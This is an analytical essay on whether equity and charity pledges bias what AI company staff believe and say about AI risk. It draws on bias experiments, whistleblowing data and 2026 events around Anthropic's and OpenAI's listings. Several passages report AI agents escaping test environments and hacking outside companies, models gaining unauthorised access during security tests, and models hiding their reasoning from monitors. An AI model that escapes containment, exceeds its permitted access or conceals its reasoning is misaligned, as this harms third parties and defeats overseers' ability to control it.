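Evidence from real companies supports the optimistic view less than the experiment does. Dyck and colleagues tested whether people with a financial stake in a company are more likely to expose its frauds. Investors revealed only 3 per cent of the cases. The researchers then also counted employees as investors at companies where the average option holding was above $6,699, the top quarter of their sample, and still found no sign that people with a stake were more likely to expose fraud.

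However, neither this study nor the one by Call and colleagues could easily detect the benefit the optimists expect. If an employee with shares warns managers and they correct the accounts, no shareholder sues and the case never enters the data. The data include only companies where internal warnings failed or nobody gave one.

### How taking a side changes judgment

In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the lawyer Samuel Issacharoff published an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated over a real lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and each student played one of the two. Both read the same case file and privately predicted the judge's award, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then tried to settle, and lost money to legal costs if they could not agree.

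Some students learned their role before reading the file. On average, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Other students read the file and made their predictions before they learned their role. Their gap was about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

The students' roles were assigned at random, so their prior opinions cannot explain the difference. Assigning roles after the reading had little effect on how students understood the case, so the bias must enter while people are interpreting the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this and related experiments that people weigh information selectively. Students noticed the same facts but gave more importance to those that helped their side.

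An employee of an AI company has usually accepted equity long before the first test result arrives, much like the students who knew their role from the start. The students were playing for only a few dollars, so the bias might be far stronger or far weaker in a professional with a career to protect. In their review, Babcock and Loewenstein add a case with real money, pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side chose comparison districts that favoured its position. But negotiators have good reason to exaggerate in public, so this is weaker evidence about what they believed.

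The experimenters also tested ways to remove the bias. Telling students about it in advance did not help, because they expected it to affect only the other side. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. An evaluator who feels sure of being fair may therefore gain little from a reminder about conflicts of interest, and more from having to write the best argument against releasing the model.

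*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether biased people know the truth and shade their answers. Participants valued a company that was up for sale, and some of them acted as auditors for the buyer or the seller. The auditors' public valuations leaned towards their clients. The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, which removed the reason to please a client. The private estimates leaned the same way. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article describing an early version of the work, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wrote that the sellers' auditors gave private estimates 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did.

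The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased valuations. If they had been knowingly shading the truth, the payment for accuracy should have brought the two groups much closer together. Real auditors have training and professional rules that the participants lacked, but *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Moore and colleagues had in mind the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when auditors who were formally required to be independent approved accounts that turned out to be false.

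This result is discouraging for outsiders trying to learn what AI company staff think, because promising anonymity would not remove this kind of bias.

### Optimism inside Google

From about 2005, Google let its staff bet on questions about the company, such as whether a project would finish on time. Employees traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that paid $1 sold for 70 cents, the traders as a group thought the event about 70 per cent likely. They used a play currency that could win them prizes, which gave them some reason to be accurate. Researchers could later compare the prices with what happened.

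In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied Google's internal prediction markets along with others at Ford and an unnamed company. The markets beat the companies' own expert forecasters, but traders at Google overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for the company. In an earlier draft, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) reported that newly hired employees were on the optimistic side of trades, and that this bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike.

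The most interesting result for AI companies is that Google employees made more optimistic forecasts on days when the share price did well. The workforce was the same from one day to the next, so differences between optimistic and pessimistic people cannot explain the change. Good news about Google could have raised both the share price and the chance of success, but that would not explain why the forecasts rose too much. Employees may have felt better about everything because they had just become richer, or they may have taken the rising price as proof that the company knew what it was doing.

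However, Google's shares were not assigned at random, and nobody recorded whether employees with more shares were more optimistic. Employees without shares might also become more optimistic when the company does well. The bias also shrank over time, as traders gained experience and the better ones bet against it.

### Selection and influence

The optimism of Google's new recruits has at least two possible explanations. The job, the shares or the excitement of joining may have made them optimistic (influence), or people who were already optimistic about Google may have been more likely to take a job there (selection).

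Oyer and Schaefer's *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2004) tested three theories against data on options for middle managers. Two fitted the data: options attract people who believe in the company, and they keep employees from leaving. The traditional theory, that options motivate people to work harder, did not fit, because one middle manager has hardly any effect on the share price and employees want extra pay for the risk that options add.

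Suppose one company offers a researcher $300,000 a year in cash and $700,000 in shares, while another offers $700,000 in cash. A researcher who takes the shares at face value compares $1 million with $700,000 and joins the first company. One who expects the shares to end up worth half as much compares $650,000 with $700,000 and joins the second. In a later survey, the first company's staff will be much more hopeful about its future than the second company's staff, even if owning shares never changed anyone's mind.

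The two explanations predict different results if staff gave up their shares. If influence is the cause, an evaluator who sold everything should become a better judge, at least gradually. If selection is the cause, the evaluator's views would not change. Selection is still a problem for outsiders who rely on the staff's collective opinion, because the company's workforce is a biased sample of people who understand AI. AI companies also attract some people because they fear the technology, as Kokotajlo did before joining OpenAI, so the bias need not all be towards optimism about safety. The pay package selects for belief in the company's commercial success, which is different from believing that its models are harmless.

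To tell whether owning shares changes people's views or people with certain views choose to own shares, researchers need to give people shares at random. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election, with incentives to trade them for up to seven weeks and no political messages. These voters were then more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process than people who had received nothing.

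Because the assets were assigned at random, optimists could not have selected themselves into the group that owned them. Personal gain does not explain the votes either, since the researchers found no direct financial incentive to vote a particular way, and one vote hardly ever decides an election. Participants instead became more aware of the economic cost of conflict. Ownership seems to have changed people's opinions by changing which considerations they noticed.

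*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) reports a similar shift in another field experiment. Participants who could invest freely moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality.

The experiments show that owning assets can change people's opinions about large public questions, and that this can happen without people calculating how to profit. The opinions of AI company staff who follow the share price may change in a similar way. But neither experiment involved shares in a person's own employer or tested whether ownership makes people less accurate. The Israeli voters may have reached a better-informed view by following the markets.

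### From accounting fraud to AI risk

An employee who finds falsified financial accounts knows that a wrong has occurred, and a court can confirm it from documents, whereas judging a new model too dangerous to release usually means forecasting events that may never happen. The studies of fraud therefore apply best to AI cases that most resemble fraud, such as a company claiming it ran a safety test that an evaluator knows it skipped. In such a case, based on the evidence on options and retaliation, large unvested holdings would probably make the evaluator less likely to speak publicly.

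They apply less well to a researcher who isn't sure what a test result means. The experiments on judgment are closer to that case, because their participants were also estimating something uncertain, whether an award, a company's value or a project's chance of finishing on time. Ambiguous evidence allows self-serving bias, and evidence about AI risk is often more ambiguous than a case file about a traffic accident.

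Google's traders also soon found out whether they were right, unlike safety evaluators. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each year, a safe model has none, and an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular model is dangerous. If a year passes without an accident, that chance falls only to 19.2 per cent. An evaluator who was wrongly reassured would learn almost nothing from such a year, so experience is unlikely to correct the bias as it did at Google.

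Accounting fraud mostly hurts shareholders, so an employee with shares has a reason to stop it. But most of the damage from an AI model could fall on outsiders, so the argument that owners will raise problems early is weaker for AI safety than for fraud.

Anthropic's staff held an average of roughly $44 million each at the offer price, more than 6,000 times the $6,699 per employee that Dyck and colleagues set as the dividing line for large option holdings. As a share of the company, the difference is smaller but still large. Anthropic's 1.8 billion options come to about 13 per cent of its outstanding shares, compared with 6.14 per cent at the misreporting companies where nobody blew the whistle.

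The effect of equity on speech doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to its value. An employee with $10 million in vested shares can afford to be fired, as very few people in these studies could, and an extra million matters less to them than it would to a factory worker. Larger holdings give employees more to lose by speaking up but also make them better able to bear the loss, and no study in this group measured people rich enough to show which matters more. Wealth can make people less afraid of losing their jobs, but it doesn't make them read test results more fairly, and the bias in the experiments appeared even when people had very little to gain.

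Anthropic's listing makes it possible to test directly whether owning shares affects how employees judge risk. Its share price now changes every day, and staff may sell more of their shares on dates fixed in advance. If the company regularly asked its evaluators for private estimates of the same risks, researchers could see whether the estimates fell after the share price rose, as Google's forecasts suggest they might, and whether people who sold most of their shares later changed their estimates. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers would remove most of the selection bias. The company would have to agree to share the data, including each evaluator's holdings.

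## Whether equity shapes what AI company insiders say about risk

Staff at frontier AI developers warn about their own products far more openly than employees in most industries do. How strongly this counts against the idea that equity keeps them quiet depends on what they warn about, because some warnings benefit shareholders and others hurt them. A statement is better evidence of the speaker's independence when it goes against their financial interest.

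### Which way a shareholder's interest points

| Statement | Shareholder's interest | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Our models are very powerful | For | Investors and customers pay for capable models |
| Our models could be catastrophic | Unclear | It implies power but invites regulation and lawsuits |
| My company is safer than its rivals | For | It attracts staff and customers |
| Regulation is needed | Unclear | Some rules hurt rivals more, others hurt the company |
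| Development should stop | Against | The share price depends on future growth |

Outsiders can check claims about how powerful a released model is by using it, so a biased insider does little harm in that case. Unreleased models are harder to check, though companies sometimes publish results from them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

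The claim to be safer than rivals is just as convenient and much harder to check, because checking it means comparing what goes on inside several companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company benefits commercially because many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and customers sometimes respond similarly. Some outsiders reject the claim. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Readers would want to know whether he kept any OpenAI equity, just as they would want to know the holdings of an Anthropic employee who said the opposite.

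Calling for AI development to stop is the clearest way for insiders to speak against the value of their own shares. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 17 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying mainly for growth, and a ban on training better models would remove much of that growth. Such a call does not go against the financial interest of insiders who have sold their shares or whose company is so far behind that a halt would rescue it.

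Warnings of catastrophe can raise or lower the value of an employee's shares. Suppose a frightening statement raises the share price by 1 per cent because investors conclude that the technology must be very powerful. The hypothetical employee with $5.81 million in shares gains $58,100. Suppose the statement also makes lawmakers more likely to pass a law that would cut the share price by 30 per cent, costing the employee $1,743,000. The expected loss exceeds the gain if the statement raises the probability of the law by more than 3.3 percentage points. A researcher's post will rarely have much effect on the share price or the law's chances, but a chief executive's essay might. Before their planned listings, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that business was growing and governments that the risks were acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic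 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Whether regulation helps or hurts an AI company depends on the rules. A safety audit costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. A limit on how fast models improve could preserve the leader's position or hold the leader back while others caught up. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expected the first outcome, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

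### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics often call AI companies' talk of catastrophe a kind of advertising. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk also read as a "positioning statement". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes how, that June, the two companies issued warnings, released bigger models and filed for stock market listings within about two weeks of each other. Anthropic disclosed at the time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. It presented the figure as a sign that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human oversight, but a business choosing an AI supplier could easily take it as a recommendation for Claude.

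The available accounts describe insiders as more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what would be expected if their warnings were only marketing. Coxon, who had forfeited his Anthropic grant by leaving, wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them privately, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about his resignation (paddo, 2026). Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were more concerned, Fortune (2026) reported. But both accounts come from people who have worked at the companies, and calling a product "too powerful to control" also makes it sound impressive.

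Anthropic also put its warnings in its prospectus. Risk factors fill more than 90 pages, about a third of the document, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Every company that goes public has to list its risks, and investors can sue over important omissions, so lawyers have reason to include everything. The passage is therefore weak evidence that executives are afraid, but a prospectus is also an unlikely place for marketing. Anthropic's also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, which few companies would use to promote themselves.

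Actions that cost money are better evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and Amodei disclosed a training delay a few days later, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so shareholders may have wanted the delay too. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI lost time against its rivals by pausing, although a second incident might have done it more harm.

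Companies can profit from general warnings about AI risk, which probably makes them more tolerant of staff who issue them. But the claim that such warnings are marketing poorly explains what the staff believe.

### The replies to Coxon

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Stanciuc. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans behaves as people intend. He added that the company was not clearly on track to have such a plan.

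Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for extreme caution. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo argues that this agreement is why the posts spread so widely, since employers had stayed silent when earlier researchers resigned with similar warnings.

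Hubinger probably has a lot of Anthropic equity, and he wrote this ten weeks before the listing. In late November, Mills still described him as the company's alignment lead. So equity does not always stop senior staff from saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, or that their employer has no solution.

His reply is weaker evidence about criticism that could hurt Anthropic specifically. Hubinger's warning applied to every company trying to build superintelligence, and he defended his employer's effort. Saying that a named model was unsafe, or that managers had ignored a test result, would directly threaten the share price and probably breach confidentiality. Marks came closest to this kind of criticism when he mentioned that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments, but the companies had already disclosed this.

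### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list of signers made that day has 1,134 entries, 867 of them with names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Hubinger and Coxon signed, Coxon six weeks before he resigned.

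thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of staff who signed the letter: 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. If equity simply kept people quiet, Anthropic's rate should have been lower than DeepMind's, because DeepMind's researchers depend much less on AI for their wealth. But Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so most signers at these two companies were agreeing with their employer.

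The letter also asked little of shareholders. Its premise was that each company faces too much competition to slow down alone, and a government-run mechanism would bind rivals too. Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling" because it did not state how likely disaster might be. thezvi defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

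The vagueness also means a signature shows little about a signer's views, as The Decoder noted from the signers' comments. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the 2024 open letter, signed this one while hoping any governance tools would not be excessive.

Seventy signers added comments, and some went well beyond the letter. Among those who gave their names, Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely, and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that politicians still thought AI's capabilities might be marketing, while staff were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four.

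That person was one of 267 anonymous signers, nearly a quarter of the total. The anonymous signers may have feared harassment or press attention more than they feared their employers. Still, if that many wanted anonymity for a letter that chief scientists had signed, more would presumably want it for a statement that their managers opposed.

### What staff say anonymously

Five days after Anthropic's listing, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that models were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits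 over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

Most people who used their names said that AI was dangerous and that governments should prepare to slow it, while those who said that training should stop or that their own executives would put profit first mostly withheld their names. Equity could explain the difference, since the anonymous statements most threaten the share price. But confidentiality agreements forbid staff to discuss unreleased models whether or not they own shares, and nobody wants to lose their job. The sources are also few compared with a combined workforce of many thousands, so the report cannot show how common these doubts are.

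Some insiders favoured keeping the strongest models internal and selling products made with them. This would cost shareholders much less than a halt in training. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is surely true of a model that might escape its test environment.

### Why people who fear AI keep building it

Equity may influence what insiders think should be done about the danger more than whether they admit it. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei agreed with much of Coxon's warning but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he explains that pacing does not mean halting training. paddo concluded that the two men agreed about the danger and disagreed about who should be in charge.

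The disagreement depends largely on what would happen if one careful company stopped. Suppose an insider puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if their company carries on. If it stopped, the chance might rise to 12 per cent because less careful rivals would take the lead, or fall to 9 per cent because one fewer competitor would be pushing everyone to hurry. An insider who expects 12 per cent should stay and keep building, while one who expects 9 per cent should want the company to stop. No experiment can measure which is right. Self-serving bias can most easily affect judgments like this, because people in the experiments on bias read ambiguous evidence in favour of their own side.

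There are also good non-financial reasons to think a rival would do worse. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not trust its leaders on safety. Amodei dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, years before he had any Anthropic shares. He also fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. He hopes that AI will cure diseases, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

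Competition alone can produce the same result. Axios compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer that all hold back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Even a company whose staff had no financial stake would face this problem if it thought its rivals were reckless.

People with different financial interests have reached similar conclusions. Altman, who held no OpenAI equity as of February 2026, has also said that the industry may have to pace development, without calling for a halt. He is an imperfect comparison because his power and reputation depend on OpenAI. Until the Hugging Face incident, thezvi, who writes independently and considers the risk grave, opposed forcing a slowdown because the available tools were poor and it seemed too early.

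Amodei has moved towards favouring a slowdown while his stake has grown. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. If shares simply determined opinions, he should have moved the other way. A critic such as Karpf might answer that Anthropic had taken the lead by then, and that leaders have the most to gain from an orderly race.

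People who decide that development should stop tend to leave, as Coxon did, or never join, so the remaining staff would mostly favour continuing even if equity had never changed anyone's mind. Continuing to work at a company while giving grave warnings is therefore only weak evidence of bias, since people who sincerely believe the argument about rivals would do the same.

### Anthropic's interview question

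Anthropic tries to choose people who care about more than money. Every candidate takes a culture interview that includes a question about a safety decision that sends the stock to zero, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the interview, and candidates were describing it on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, in 2025. Interviewers work from suggestions rather than a script, so some candidates remember a question about a stock crash and others a more general one about safety and revenue.

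Answering the interview question honestly may count against candidates. The Blind user who admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

The question also works poorly on candidates who expect it, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Suppose half of all candidates apply for the mission and half for the money, and that 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second give a good answer. Then 57 per cent of those who pass are mission-driven. If coaching raises the second group's success rate to 75 per cent, that figure falls to 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent among all candidates.

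Even if candidates answer honestly, their answers show only what they believe before they own any shares. The question also asks about too extreme a case. A person might sincerely accept a share price of zero to prevent a disaster and still talk themselves out of a two-month delay that would lower the price by 5 per cent, because the need for the delay would be much less obvious.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made a similar point about ordinary decisions in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said that if staff make choices that are good for safety but bad for profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary and "not bend" to business pressure.

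Anthropic's past sacrifices do not settle whether equity shapes what its insiders say about risk, though Amodei says the company has given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. It lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but its Claude app then reached the top of the American download charts. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the refusal had hurt Anthropic overall.

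### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend the comparison of evaluators' private estimates before and after they sell shares to include what staff say in public. They should ask how dangerous the company's models are, whether development should stop and, most importantly, how much worse things would be if a rival took the lead.

After shares vest, employees can resign without losing them, but they still have a financial stake in the company until they sell. If equity mainly affects what employees say publicly, they should become more outspoken after a large block vests, while their private answers about risk stay the same. If it affects their judgment, their private answers should change after they sell.

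Vesting dates are useful for studying whether equity affects what employees say about risk, because companies set them when they make a grant, before any later change in an employee's opinion. Sales are harder to interpret because an employee may sell after losing faith in the company. Researchers could look instead at sales under preset trading plans, whose dates the employee chose months earlier. Anthropic or OpenAI could also start by using their existing records to compare the vested and unvested holdings of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" with those of similar colleagues who did not.

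The study could easily detect a large effect. Suppose 100 evaluators sell most of their shares under such plans and 100 keep theirs, and that a person's estimate of a risk typically shifts by about 10 percentage points between surveys for no particular reason. The study would then have a good chance of detecting an average difference of 4 points between the groups. But for the insider deciding whether a rival would make things worse, the choice between staying and stopping depended on a gap of only 3 points, between 9 and 12 per cent, so a bias large enough to reverse that decision could easily go undetected.

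## Whether pledging shares to charity removes the conflict

Many of the people Anthropic has made rich say they will give much of the money away. If shares distort judgment because their owner wants the money, promising it to charity could remove the conflict, depending on how firm the promise is and how much the owner cares about the charities.

### Promises, contracts and completed gifts

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have no legal duty to give anything, and they have not settled the dates, amounts or recipients. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that critics of the Giving Pledge,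 a similar promise signed by many billionaires, complain that most signers have yet to keep it.

Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of equity. It once gave three shares for each one an employee pledged, on up to half of a grant. Its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, now offers one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of a grant. Longer-serving staff keep the old ratio, and about half the workforce takes part. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff had pledged $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would match it with $53 billion, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock earns the three-to-one rate. The matching dilutes other shareholders, as Weinberg pointed out to investors before the listing in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

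A staff pledge can be firmer than the founders' promise. One Anthropic employee described their pledge of half their equity as legally binding. Even so, most staff cannot donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

Much of the stock will probably go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities that pass money on to other charities. The donor gives shares to the fund, usually claims a tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants, which the charity normally makes. The donor cannot take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

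OpenAI employees could donate equity only with the company's permission, which it gave in 2025 after a long delay. A holding worth $100,000 at OpenAI's early 2024 valuation would have grown to about $580,000 by October 2025, before dilution. The delay could therefore have increased what charities received, but employees who planned to give had to keep their shares until then.

In October 2026 Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, not a charity, which lets Anthropic choose between forms of giving.

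| Arrangement | Can the giver back out? | Who owns the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | Yes | The co-founders |
| Binding staff pledge | No | The employee, until the gift |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund | No | The charity running the fund |
| Completed gift of OpenAI equity | No | The recipient |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic controls the spending | A company Anthropic owns |

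### What a pledge does to the giver's motives

Someone who pledges 80 per cent of $10 million in shares keeps $2 million for themselves. If the share price halves, they lose $1 million instead of $5 million. But the charities they hoped to help lose $4 million, and a company match would make that loss larger.

| Pledge from $10 million of shares | Own loss if the price halves | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
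| None | $5 million | $0 |
| 80%, no match | $1 million | $4 million |
| 25%, matched one to one | $3.75 million | $2.5 million |
| 50%, matched three to one | $2.5 million | $10 million |

Whether the pledge weakens the person's overall interest in the share price depends on *w*, the value they place on a dollar for charity relative to a dollar of their own. With the three-to-one match, a halving of the price costs them the equivalent of $2.5 million plus *w* times $10 million, which is more than the $5 million they would lose without the pledge if *w* is above 0.25. The threshold is 0.5 for the one-to-one match and 1 for the unmatched 80 per cent pledge.

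People who pledge for the charities' sake probably already meet these thresholds. Under the three-to-one match, giving up $1 sends $4 to charity, which is worthwhile only for someone whose *w* is at least 0.25. The other two cases work the same way. Pledging therefore tends to attract the people whose interest in the share price it increases. It can still reduce the interest of someone who pledges for tax reasons, to fit in with colleagues or to remove a temptation.

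The calculation also treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is truer of charity than of personal spending. An employee who already has $10 million may not care much about another million to spend, but a malaria-net charity can use an extra million almost as well as the one before. Wealth could therefore make employees who keep their money care less about the share price, without having that effect on those who give it away.

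Pledges can also make resigning more expensive. If the hypothetical employee had pledged half of their 30,000 unvested shares, with a three-to-one match that covered only shares that vest, quitting would cost them about $1.2 million instead of $2.49 million, but charities would lose nearly $5 million.

After giving away 80 per cent of their shares, each founder would still have a personal stake of about $4 billion at the offer price. The founders could also give shares away without losing control. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder who gave away 98 per cent could still help decide how to cast the special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the ordinary shareholder vote. The pledge therefore does little to reduce any influence the founders' position has on their judgment.

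### Why the motive is hard to notice

Suppose an evaluator holds $10 million in shares, has pledged 80 per cent of them to charity, and is deciding whether to recommend a delay that would lower the share price by 5 per cent. The delay would cost the evaluator $100,000. Most people know that this is a bad reason to call a model safe, and a conscientious evaluator would try to ignore it. The delay would also cost charities $400,000. If charities could save a life for every $5,000, that money would save 80 lives, and a conscientious evaluator may feel obliged to consider them. The share price could therefore influence an evaluator who honestly reports no greedy motive.

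Some experimental evidence suggests that people are more willing to do wrong when others benefit. In 2011 the management researcher Scott Wiltermuth reported that people were more likely to cheat when they split the proceeds with someone else, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept everything. His participants knew they were cheating, though, whereas the evaluator may sincerely misread a test result.

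Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gives a similar motive to staff who have pledged nothing. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline, which is reportedly the offer price. At $83 a share, the fund was worth about $70 billion. At $124.50, with the extra shares, it would be worth about $148 billion. A 50 per cent rise in the share price would more than double the fund, so an employee who admires its aims has a strong reason to want the company to grow.

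This motive ends when somebody sells the shares. If a donor-advised fund sells them at once and invests the proceeds elsewhere, the value of the donor's gifts no longer depends on the employer, though the value of any shares the donor kept still does. While Anthropic was private, Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* offered another way to do this. An employee would pledge $25,000 of stock, Anthropic would add $75,000, and an outside donor would pay $100,000 in cash to the employee's chosen charity in return for the financial interest in the shares. The risk would pass to somebody who did not work at Anthropic. Employees who expect the price to rise may prefer to keep the shares and give more later, which prolongs the conflict.

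### Would a donor count the harm as well?

A donor who cares about outcomes should subtract any harm the company does from the good the donated money does. On this view, pledging shares to charity is safer than holding them for personal gain, because the donor has no reason to want money that comes from endangering others.

On these numbers, this reply holds if donors count only their own gifts. The donations lost to the delay would have saved 80 lives. The delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of an accident killing a million people by more than 0.008 percentage points, or one in 12,500. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously would choose the delay.

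Somebody who wants the most good done has no reason to count only their own gifts. At the offer price, the company's fund, the staff pledges with their matches and the founders' pledges came to roughly $248 billion. If a delay caused a lasting 5 per cent fall in the share price, it would remove $12.4 billion, enough to save about 2.5 million lives at $5,000 each. To save more lives than that, the delay would have to lower the chance of an accident killing 100 million people by more than 2.5 percentage points. Charities could not spend so much so efficiently, but even at $50,000 a life the threshold would be 0.25 points, which is too small a difference for anyone to estimate reliably.

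The reply is right about what an unbiased donor would do, but it assumes that donors estimate the harm without bias. They can see the share price all day, while the chance of an accident is a matter of opinion, and experiments on self-serving bias suggest that people skew such opinions without noticing. The assumption is weakest for donors who fund AI safety research, since they may come to see a lower share price as a danger in itself. However, a short delay may lower the price only briefly and hardly affect gifts made years later.

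### Disagreement among effective altruists

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Many early Anthropic employees came from the movement, though the company's founders now distance themselves from it. Members have argued online about whether staff should hold equity at all.

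The employee with the binding pledge thought equity hardly affected their decisions, because colleagues' pledges to similar causes already accounted for nearly all of the employee's altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They did not notice the money influencing them when they argued inside the company for expensive precautions. They thought social surroundings, including the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, mattered far more.

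Another participant objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. The objection seems right, since the biased valuers in the experiments appeared to believe their own figures. Giving up equity would not fully solve the problem either, because colleagues have also made pledges, and an employee with no shares might still want Anthropic's money to reach the causes they support.

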